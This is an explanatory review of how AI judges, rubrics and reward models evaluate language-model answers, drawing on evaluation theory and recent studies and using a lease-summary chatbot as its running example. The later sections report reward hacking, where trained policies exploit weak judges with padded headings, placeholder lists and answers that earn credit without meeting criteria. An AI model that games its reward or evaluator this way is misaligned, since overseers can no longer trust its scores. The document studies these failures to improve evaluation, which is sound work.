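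Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study is especially relevant to AI judges. He fitted a formula to the diagnoses that each of 29 psychologists had made from patients' personality test results. The formulas were usually a little more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, because they weighed the evidence in the same way but did so consistently.

This is serious evidence against unaided intuition at the last step, but it doesn't settle the argument between Scriven and Stake. Researchers could check the predictions against outcomes or an established diagnosis, but there is often no such check on whether one summary is better than another. An average also hides the rare case in which one fact should override everything else, which is why bars exist. And people often supplied the ratings that the formulas combined. The research therefore supports having people notice things and a formula combine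 them, but it has little bearing on Stake's claim that noticing already involves valuing.

Rules steady AI judges in a similar way. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, borrows the distinction between rules and free judgement from military wargames, where an umpire decides what each move achieves. In the 1820s, umpires used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many had switched to free judgement because the rules were too slow, and the two methods have coexisted since.

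Epstein tested both on 378 moves from a simulated policy exercise. For each move, an AI judge set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach, either by adjusting a figure from the rulebook or by choosing one freely. Epstein then ran each judge again with the same dice rolls. The second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the judge started from the rulebook and 14% to 16% when it chose freely. He notes that a judge would be expected to vary less when it starts from a given figure, and that the experiment measures how much rulings vary without showing which are right.

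### How far a verdict follows from the judge's own scores

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, whether AI judges use the criteria they are given. For each question, a judge compared a model's answer with a fixed opponent's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. It made each of these judgements on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

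If the overall verdict follows from the five scores, a formula should be able to predict it. The researchers fitted this one:

overall = b₀ + b₁(correctness) + b₂(completeness) + b₃(safety) + b₄(conciseness) + b₅(style) + error

The regression picks the values of b that make the squared errors as small as possible. Each of b₁ to b₅ is then the weight the judge seems to give that criterion, whatever it says about its priorities. The fit is measured by R²:

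R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation in the overall verdicts)

An R² of 1 means anyone with the five scores could calculate the verdict exactly, and 0 means the scores don't help predict it. Feuer and colleagues call the result *schematic adherence*. They also fitted a more flexible formula that includes squares and products of the scores, which lets style, for example, count for more when correctness is high. A judge that applied something like a bar should fit this version better.

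| Judge | R², simple formula | R², flexible formula | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

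The flexible formula barely helps, so hidden bars probably don't explain much. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics and that rankings based on their verdicts can be mostly noise.

Another possible explanation is the prompt, which told each judge to consider how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness most of the weight on a maths problem and style more weight on a poem. One formula fitted to all 500 questions would then leave a lot unexplained, even if every verdict followed sensibly from its scores. The researchers describe a way to fit separate weights to groups of similar questions, but they didn't use it for the figures in the table.

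Without reasoning, the DeepSeek judge gave unreadable scores 13% to 17% of the time, and the researchers recorded these as "no preference", which could distort the fit. All four judges are also well behind current models.

A high R² doesn't prove good behaviour either. In most cases, the judges' scores on different criteria correlated above 0.93, so a judge that ranked a model high on correctness nearly always ranked it high on style too. A judge could form a vague overall preference for one answer first, then score it higher on all five criteria to match. Its R² would be close to 1 even though the criteria had no influence on its preference. GPT-4o-mini's 0.74 could reflect careful use of the rubric, a halo effect, or some of each.

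Better instructions may reduce the overlap. *RubricOpt* (2026) reports that under an old prompt, a judge's scores on at least two criteria were perfectly correlated. The highest correlation fell to 0.362 under a new prompt that asked for two strengths and two weaknesses before any scores and capped scores for specified faults.

### Noise, bias or a missing criterion

The unexplained part of a verdict could be random variation, a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers, or a response to real quality that the five criteria leave out. Scriven would suspect random variation or bias, while Stake would want to look for quality that the criteria miss.

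In a follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) call the unexplained part "implicit bias". They define bias as a systematic deviation from an ideal judgement caused by anything the rubric doesn't capture, and they add random noise to the scores to limit its influence. That is reasonable if one trusts the rubric completely. But their definition can also count a judge's good sense as bias, as when a judge scores Answer A higher on most criteria but prefers B because a tenant who relied on A could lose a month's rent.

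Repeating the judgements would separate out the noise. Suppose R² is 0.40, leaving 60% of the variation unexplained. If the unexplained parts of two runs have a correlation of 0.5, about half of that 60% is random and the other half recurs. The second run should use a different wording and reverse the order of the answers, since a judge that always favours the first answer will do so again if the order stays the same. Zhu (2026) warns in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeated runs under a single prompt show only the randomness in how a model generates text, not whether the verdict depends on the wording of the instructions.

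The part that recurs could still be bias or quality, and a developer can edit the answers to find out which. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges with edits that should change a verdict and edits that shouldn't. For example, adding headings to Answer B should have little effect on the verdict, but correcting the notice period in Answer A should have a large one. If only the headings change the overall verdict, the judge is biased. The paper also proves that neither a judge's reliability nor its validity limits the other, so a judge can be very consistent and still be wrong.

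Edits only work for qualities someone has already thought of. To find out whether a judge responds to anything else, the developer needs an independent verdict, such as the choices of lawyers who have read the lease and the summaries but not the AI's scores. She can then repeat Goldberg's comparison by checking whether the judge's overall verdict or the formula fitted to its own scores better predicts the lawyers' choices. If the formula predicts better, the judge's departures from it are probably making its verdicts worse, and she should use the formula. If the overall verdict predicts better, it reflects something that the judge's criterion scores or the fixed weights miss.

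Nobody seems to have run this comparison on the Arena-Hard verdicts. It would take fairly little effort, and the most useful part might be reading the pairs where the verdict and the formula disagree most. If a judge keeps choosing B when its own scores favour A, the reason may be a preference for short answers, or it may be the notice period error, which lowered A's correctness score by one point but should have disqualified it.

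## Merit and worth: good in general and good for this user

The wrong notice period in Answer A matters so much because the tenant is about to leave. A tenant who has just moved in and wants to know who repairs the boiler might read the same summary and lose no money from the error. The summary is equally inaccurate for both, but it does far more harm to the tenant who is leaving. Evaluators therefore separate merit from worth, and the two need different evidence.

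### Expert norms and local knowledge

Guba and Lincoln (2001), in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*, treat merit as a quality of the thing itself and worth as its fit with a local setting, a distinction they had worked out in a 1980 paper. Bauer (2019), in *Quão ‘bom’ é suficiente?*, quotes their reasons for keeping the two apart. Criteria of merit change slowly and people tend to agree on them, whereas criteria of worth can change quickly with economic or social conditions and depend on values that differ between and within groups.

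Scriven's example of buying a car illustrates the difference between merit and worth. Reliability is a criterion of merit for any car, and he thinks this is true by definition. He also notes that the runner-up in a ranking can be a good buy if it costs much less. The winner still has more merit, but the runner-up may be worth more to someone on a budget.

A lawyer can judge the merit of a lease summary from the lease, the summary and her knowledge of what competent summaries contain. To judge its worth to a tenant, she has to know when he plans to move, what he can read and what other options he has. Scriven's *Key Evaluation Checklist* has separate entries for costs, which include time and stress as well as money, and for "critical competitors", meaning other ways to get much the same benefit. It recommends looking for one that is much cheaper and nearly as good, and one that is better but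 costs more. For the tenant, these might be reading the notice clause himself and paying a solicitor. If the landlord has already sent him the correct notice period, even a perfect summary is worth little to him.

Bauer argues that merit doesn't guarantee a program's worth, but that a program without merit can't have worth because it does its job too badly to meet anyone's needs. The second claim seems right for a summary that gets the crucial term wrong, but it is too strong as a general rule. A clumsy summary in the only language a tenant reads is worth more to him than an elegant one he can't read.

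Under the checklist, evaluators establish at the start whether the client wants a judgement of merit or of worth, and Guba and Lincoln would put the answer in the contract. The MT-Bench prompt doesn't specify which judgement to make. It lists accuracy, which is mostly a matter of merit, next to helpfulness, which depends on who needs help. It includes no information about the user beyond the question, so the judge has to assume what kind of person is asking.

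The resulting score mixes merit and worth. A 6 out of 10 could mean an excellent summary that suits few tenants or a mediocre one that suits most of them. The developer would fix the first by finding out who is asking and the second by improving the summaries. If the average score rises to 7 after training, the summaries may have become more accurate, or they may be better suited to whoever the annotators had in mind.

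### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from people whose needs differ. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data. In their opening example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes, so they prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who can't afford college without the grant.

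The same thing can happen with leases. Suppose 60% of annotators think like tenants who are staying and 40% like tenants who are leaving, and nobody records which annotators are in which group. The annotators compare three summaries, whose value to each group is shown below on a scale of 0 to 10. Each annotator picks whichever is more valuable to their group.

| Summary | Staying (60%) | Leaving (40%) | Average value | Average share of comparisons won | Reward model's score |
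|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short overview | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 80% | 1.24 |
| Guide to giving notice | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 40% | 0 |
| Guide to repairs | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 30% | −0.31 |

Everyone prefers the overview to the repairs guide, and 60% prefer it to the notice guide, so it wins 80% of its comparisons on average. This average is a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

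Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning puts answers in the order of their Borda counts. The reason is visible in the Bradley-Terry model. Training changes the scores until no small adjustment would make the recorded choices more probable. If annotators compare every pair equally often, that happens when, for each answer i,

sum of observed win shares against each rival j = sum of σ(r(i) − r(j))

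The right-hand side is the model's predicted total, which is always higher for answers with higher scores. So the answer that wins most often on average must get the highest score.

In the example, that is the overview, although the notice guide has by far the highest average value. A choice records which summary an annotator prefers, but not by how much. Tenants who are staying lose 2 points if they get the notice guide instead of the overview, while tenants who are leaving lose 8 points if they get the overview instead.

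The result also differs from a simple majority vote. In a direct comparison, 60% prefer the repairs guide to the notice guide, yet the repairs guide gets the lower score because it loses every comparison with the overview. If the developer removed the overview, the other two would swap places. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other drafts are in the set.

Average value is an imperfect target too, because it assumes that a point of benefit to one tenant equals a point to another. Comparisons can't establish this, and many economists would dispute it. The two rules agree when people differ only by the same random noise around a shared view. The theorem matters most when a minority has a great deal at stake, which a developer can't tell from the pooled choices.

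To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting annotators' choices. They tried this on data that mixed labels from annotators judging helpfulness with labels from annotators judging harmlessness. Choosing answers by the low end of the range made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

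### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained individual labels that had been public only in combined form, from two datasets. Four annotators had judged each of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five had scored each of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Not counting cases where every preference was slight, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

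The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The table gives the six that don't involve a model refusing a request. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
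| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation, and one of the answers brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. In each case, either answer might be right for some users.

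Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. Three of the researchers labelled a further 50 examples from each dataset and agreed only moderately. Errors also played a part in nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 cases, where one annotator may have missed what another saw. Lease summaries could produce both kinds of disagreement. Two annotators who disagree about headings may both be right, but if they disagree about whether the notice period is correct, one has misread the lease.

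Reward models mostly fail to distinguish contested pairs, where annotators disagree about which answer is better, from pairs where they agree. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. Skywork-Reward, a strong public model at the time, favoured one answer with an average probability of 84% on agreed pairs, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made models less confident in general, but the researchers report that the models still scored contested pairs much like agreed ones.

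When annotators are evenly split, either answer would do for a single choice, but in training the reward model breaks the tie in the same direction every time, so the policy learns to write for one side. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

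AI judges also tend to pick a winner where people disagree. The researchers found that judges penalised models for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request and for refusing an unsafe one. The first penalty is especially unfortunate, because a chatbot that asks the tenant "are you planning to move out?" is collecting the information it needs to write something of worth to them.

### Telling the judge who is asking

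In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the judge has that information. They estimated that about three-quarters of the queries in popular chatbot benchmarks leave out something an evaluator would need to know. An evaluator judging answers to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", for example, might need to know how much biology the user has studied. The researchers had a language model write follow-up questions with possible answers, and gave these to judges along with the query.

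With the added context, agreement between judges rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some pairings of models, judges switched which model they preferred. Judges also cited surface qualities such as style less often, perhaps because they no longer had to rely on them. The models' default answers seemed to suit users in rich Western countries better than users elsewhere, a difference that a single average score would have hidden.

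The contexts were synthetic, so these results show that verdicts depend on the assumed user, not that the new verdicts were right for any real user. Two judges who read that a user is "a beginner" may share a wrong idea of what beginners want.

### Saying whom the verdict is for

A developer could make every verdict relative to a specific user. For example, the developer tells the judge that the tenant wants to leave in June and reads English as a second language, then asks which summary is better for him. This option comes closest to a judgement of worth, but someone has to collect the information, and tenants may not want to give it. The chatbot should also get this information, because otherwise the judge is marking its answer against a need the chatbot had no information about.

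Another option is to give separate verdicts for separate groups. In the example above, the overview scores 6 for tenants who are staying and 2 for those who are leaving. If the developer sets a minimum score of 3 for each group, only the notice guide passes. The *Key Evaluation Checklist* supports this approach, warning that failures may need their own treatment regardless of the average improvement.

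Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and argues that evaluation should report distributions instead of single verdicts. Her benchmark compares the probabilities a model gives to different answers with the responses people gave in the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, the model she tested was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. Developers can use the benchmark to see whose views a model resembles. Johnson doesn't intend it to settle whose views the model should resemble, so a developer who can release only one model still has to choose.

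The easiest option is to give a general verdict and state its scope, such as "better for tenants who want an overview; not tested on tenants giving notice". The checklist's entry on generalizability covers whether results would hold for other recipients, in other places and at later times, and a leaderboard could include the answers in a few lines. A general verdict is reasonable for merit, which varies less from user to user than worth does. Readers may ignore the stated scope, but it at least stops a developer from presenting the verdict as one on worth.

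### Who should make the judgement

None of these options settles who decides what a summary is worth. MacDonald's 2019 review places evaluators on a scale, adapted from Alkin and colleagues, by how much of the judgement they keep for themselves. At one end, Scriven makes the judgement the evaluator's sole responsibility so that people with a stake in the result can't influence it. Further along, evaluators write rubrics and reach the verdict with stakeholders. At the other end, evaluators supply the data and leave clients or readers to judge, because they think a thing's value depends on the context and the person.

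Guba and Lincoln are near that end. In their procedure, the evaluator forms groups of 10 to 12 people, one for each set of stakeholders, including any "victims" of the program. Each group negotiates its own view and sends representatives to a further round, where the evaluator's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. The report includes only judgements that the relevant stakeholders have agreed to, and unresolved issues are left for another evaluation.

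For a lease chatbot, the groups might be tenants, landlords, housing advisers and the developer. They couldn't negotiate over each answer, but they could negotiate the criteria an AI judge applies. Requiring agreement is a serious weakness, though. If landlords object to a criterion requiring summaries to point out unenforceable clauses, the report will contain no recommendation on the subject, however much tenants need the warning. Guba and Lincoln also require participants who can communicate well enough to negotiate, and accept that this may exclude children.

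Scriven's position has the opposite weakness. It protects the verdict from interested parties, but they often know things about worth that the evaluator doesn't. Wehipeihana, a Māori evaluator whom MacDonald cites, asks whether an evaluator has the cultural knowledge to interpret the data at all. Davidson advises asking whose expertise is needed to get the reasoning right and, separately, who has a right to take part. For a lease summary, the expertise needed is a lawyer's on whether the terms are correct, and the tenant's on whether he can understand them and what he plans to do. This division of labour seems sensible, but Guba and Lincoln would resist it. They hold that there is no objective truth about an evaluand, so people construct even judgements of merit.

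Consulting everyone still doesn't determine how much each person's needs should count. Bauer describes both *prescriptive* theories of valuing, which argue for particular values, and *descriptive* ones, which report the values people hold. House's theory is prescriptive because he thinks an evaluation should be based on a conception of justice. An evaluator who agreed with him might give extra weight to the students who need the Pell Grant. A purely descriptive evaluator would report that most customers prefer to read about something else.

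The British evaluator Barry MacDonald's main argument in *Evaluation and the Control of Education* (1974) was that evaluators should make such political commitments explicit. He described three stances. A bureaucratic evaluator serves the officials in charge and accepts their values, an autocratic one relies on expert authority, and a democratic one, the kind he admitted he favoured, informs the whole community. By his classification, an AI judge that applies a developer's own guidelines is a bureaucratic evaluator, even if the developer describes its scores as human preferences.

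## When a model is trained on the verdict

An AI judge that wrongly passes one lease summary in twenty does limited harm if it scores each summary once, but it can do much more as a source of reward. Whenever it passes a wrong summary, training makes the policy slightly more likely to write another like it, so the mistakes the judge misses become more common. Each medical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. A flaw in the judge that one answer in a thousand triggers would come up about 150 times in such a run, even if training didn't make such answers more common.

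### Campbell's law and two uses of evaluation

Evaluators knew about this problem long before reward models existed. In 1976 Donald Campbell, a psychologist who helped found program evaluation, argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school project in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. A contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Scores rose but no longer showed what the pupils had learned.

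A policy has no motive to cheat and doesn't need one, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Evaluators also distinguish *formative* from *summative* evaluation, terms that Scriven introduced in 1967. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are still working on it, and summative evaluation helps someone decide whether to adopt, buy or release it. In Stake's well-known illustration, the cook's tasting of the soup is formative and the guests' tasting is summative. Rewarding a policy's answers is a formative use of a judge, and deciding whether to release the policy is a summative one. A person who receives formative feedback can discount it if they have reason to doubt it, but the training algorithm receives only the score.

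### Over-optimisation of reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

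best-of-N sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects how fast over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more training data allowed more improvement before the decline, but didn't prevent it.

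### Single scores against rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a result that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set completely fails to capture. The survey uses this result against single scores, but it also applies to checklists, which are finite, fixed sets of criteria. It counts against the survey's view that the structure of rubrics itself makes them harder to exploit than a single opaque number.

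The experiments are more favourable to rubrics. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for 500 steps with rewards from several sources and averaged its scores on 12 tests of maths, coding, reasoning, knowledge and chat. The table compares those averages with how accurately each source picks the better answer on RewardBench 2. A small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, applied the rubrics unless the table names another size.

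| Source of the reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Average score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 |
| Rubrics written by Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| EvoLM, 0.6B judge | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| EvoLM, 14B judge | 67.6 | 69.0 |

The most accurate source trained the worst policy, probably because RewardBench 2 tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy towards answers unlike any in that set. EvoLM tries to keep its criteria up to date by alternating between 50 steps of training the policy and 50 steps of training the same model to write rubrics. The model is rewarded for a rubric that leads the judge to score the policy's recent answers above its older ones, which assumes that the recent answers are better. If the policy had started to exploit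 the judge, the model would learn to write rubrics that reward the exploit.

The table also gives reason for caution about how much the policy learned from any of these rewards. Most RewardBench 2 items require picking the best of four answers, so the 0.6B judge did no better than guessing, yet the policy trained on its verdicts still averaged 67.9. Much of that average probably reflects what Qwen3-8B could already do, in which case the reward model made its policy worse. More than half of the reward model's 9.6-point deficit against EvoLM comes from two tests, one of coding and one of logic puzzles. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports a similar 9.5-point lead for its own changing rubrics, but over the same reward model.

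Li and colleagues also say that the most accurate variant of EvoLM never trained the best policy, but their figures show this in five of the seven groups of variants, mostly by less than a point. Accuracy on fixed answers is therefore a poor guide to which reward to train on, though this doesn't mean a developer should prefer an inaccurate one.

### The same decline with rubrics

Performance can also peak and then decline when a model is trained on rubric rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on a hard subset of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell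 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then the policy's answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same subset for every answer to a prompt. Examiners do something similar when they don't announce which parts of a syllabus they will test. Leaving out about half the criteria barely changed the peak scores but reduced the decline that followed. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's average score was 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% when all the criteria were used, and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2%. These figures come from one training run per condition.

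Some of the decline comes from the judge crediting criteria that answers don't meet. To measure this, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

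In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and deleted everything that met the criterion they had been credited for. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. In one case, a criterion required the policy to ask where a patient lived, and the judge passed it for only remarking that guidelines vary by region.

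Those figures look much worse than the near-human accuracy that Peng and colleagues found, partly because their best judges were stronger models. The answers being judged also differ, because a policy in training has had thousands of chances to drift towards whatever its judge gets wrong. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy before training can't assume that the judge will be as accurate at the end.

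### Rubrics that reward inclusion

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the policy trained by the stronger judge. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

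The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something or on the judge verifying that a claim was true. Listing what a lease summary should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead a tenant. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share it met of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

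Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and no doctors took part in the comparison. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in its physician criteria and attributes much of it to adding up the scores. The two explanations are compatible, because a rubric made mostly of "contains" criteria has many easy points to add up.

### Weights that change during training

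To an evaluator, a criterion's weight represents how much the criterion matters. Several recent training methods instead use weights to focus the policy's learning where it will help most. If a policy nearly always gets notice periods right but writes in legal jargon, it makes sense to give clarity more weight for a while, even though clarity hasn't become more important to tenants.

MetaRubric changes the weights cautiously. It sorts criteria into four classes, from "nice to have" to things an answer must never do, and gives each class a base weight. After each stage of training, a separate check measures how often the policy fails each group of criteria, and the system adjusts the group's weight:

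weight = base weight × e^τ, where τ increases by η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

Suppose the policy fails one group 60% of the time, the average failure rate is 30%, and the step size η is 0.5. Then τ rises by 0.15 and the weight by about 16%. A cap keeps each adjustment within the smallest gap between neighbouring classes, and another rule stops a "nice to have" from overtaking a "must have" of the same type.

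Even if the classes stay in order, the verdict can change. In the earlier scoring of the two lease summaries, B beat A only if accuracy counted more than 2.5 times as much as each other criterion. If the ratio fell from 3 to 2 because the policy had become good at accuracy, accuracy would still have the highest weight, but A would win.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fully the policy's best current answers meet each criterion, as a fraction P, and makes the new weight proportional to the old weight × (1 − P)². If P is 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.25. Two criteria that started with equal weights would then differ by a factor of 25, whereas Scriven advised evaluators almost never to go above 2. Huang and colleagues tried both equal starting weights and weights that GPT-4o had set for importance, and the final weights were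 nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical proportions). They present this as robustness, but it also means that the original judgment of importance had little influence on what the policy learned.

The method does help policies learn. Across three models, it raised average scores on six tests by 1.4 to 2.5 points compared with the best fixed weights. In general chat tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average on the criteria that had been hardest for it rose from 5.24 to 5.71 out of 10, while its average on the easiest hardly changed.

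*Rubric Response Theory*, from Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrows a statistical model from school testing. It treats each criterion as an exam question and each answer as having a single hidden quality, z:

probability of meeting the criterion = Φ(a(z − b))

b is the criterion's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones, and Φ converts any number into a probability. An answer whose quality z is one unit above the difficulty meets the criterion 84% of the time if a is 1, and 98% if a is 2. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of a poor answer when a is 2. The reward is the value of z that best explains the answer's pattern of passes and failures, given a starting assumption about how quality varies.

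Yazdani and colleagues say that a criterion's points represent how much it should count, while their method measures how much its result reveals about quality. The two can differ a great deal. If polished and clumsy summaries get the notice period wrong equally often, that criterion reveals little about z and barely affects the reward, even though it matters more to the tenant than anything else on the list. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with real trade-offs may need several.

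Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with the method than with ordinary weights, but two other models did about equally well either way. The method's clearest benefit may be that it needs fewer checks. By choosing the most informative criteria to check, it kept results within 0.1 points of ordinary training with half the checks.

### Distortion and harmless changes

Changing the weights is harmless when one answer can fully meet every criterion, because that answer earns the highest reward under any set of positive weights. The weights then affect only the order in which the policy learns to meet the criteria. A lease summary can be both accurate and clear, so temporarily emphasizing clarity needn't make the final summaries less accurate if training continues long enough.

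The weights matter when criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do, because they determine which one training favors. They also matter when a criterion is wrong. Suppose a mistaken reference answer produced the criterion "states that the notice period is one month". A policy that read leases correctly would keep failing it, and those failures would lead both MetaRubric and Focal Reward to increase its weight. MetaRubric can reword criteria, but it keeps their original requirements, so rewording would not remove the mistake.

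An apparent gain can depend on the test. Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R, an earlier method that favours criteria on which the policy's answers differ, beat ordinary weights by 0.9 points on rubrics like those used in training. When Yang and colleagues tested it on new medical questions with their stronger judge, it scored 27.0%, against 28.2% for ordinary weights. The two experiments also used different training judges, so the change of test may not explain the whole difference.

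In defence of these methods, the weights they override often didn't reflect importance well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The correlation averaged only 0.195 and was negative in 10 of 48 rubrics. Better importance weights can also help training. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare criteria in pairs to decide which mattered more. Training a small model with the resulting weights raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, by 41% over the untrained model. Training with equal weights raised it by 14%.

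The more serious mistake is to report a reweighted total as a verdict. Fan and Yoon retrained a model from scratch with MetaRubric's final criteria and weights, and recovered only 5.0% of the method's gain on one medical test and 20.7% on another. When Huang and colleagues froze Focal Reward's initial weights, the policy did no better than with equal weights. In both cases, the benefit came from changing the emphasis as the policy changed. The weights at any one moment are therefore better suited to training the policy at that stage than to judging its output.

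### Separate rules and held-out criteria

A developer can avoid most of this by training the policy with one set of rules and judging it with another. Yazdani and colleagues already do this in part, since they train on estimated quality but report results using the rubric's original points.

Separating training from the release decision also lets the developer apply minimum standards at release instead of in the reward. Huang and colleagues tried two strict training rules, one that made the reward depend on hard requirements and one that emphasised an answer's worst score. On all three models, both rules trained worse policies than an equally weighted sum, by about 3 to 4 points on average. So a developer can train on a sum, which gives partial credit for progress, and still refuse to release a policy that misstates notice periods.

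The final verdict should use criteria held out from training, not just new prompts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, although the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the untrained model. HealthBench was written by different people, but 76.1% of its weight also goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Held-out criteria need to cover what the training list neglects, such as false statements and padding. An evaluator who has never seen the training list, as in Scriven's goal-free evaluation, is more likely to notice these.

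The judge should also be different from the one used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller drop in appropriateness than an independent judge did. On nearly half of the physician criteria, the same-family judge passed answers that the independent judge failed, up from about a quarter before training.

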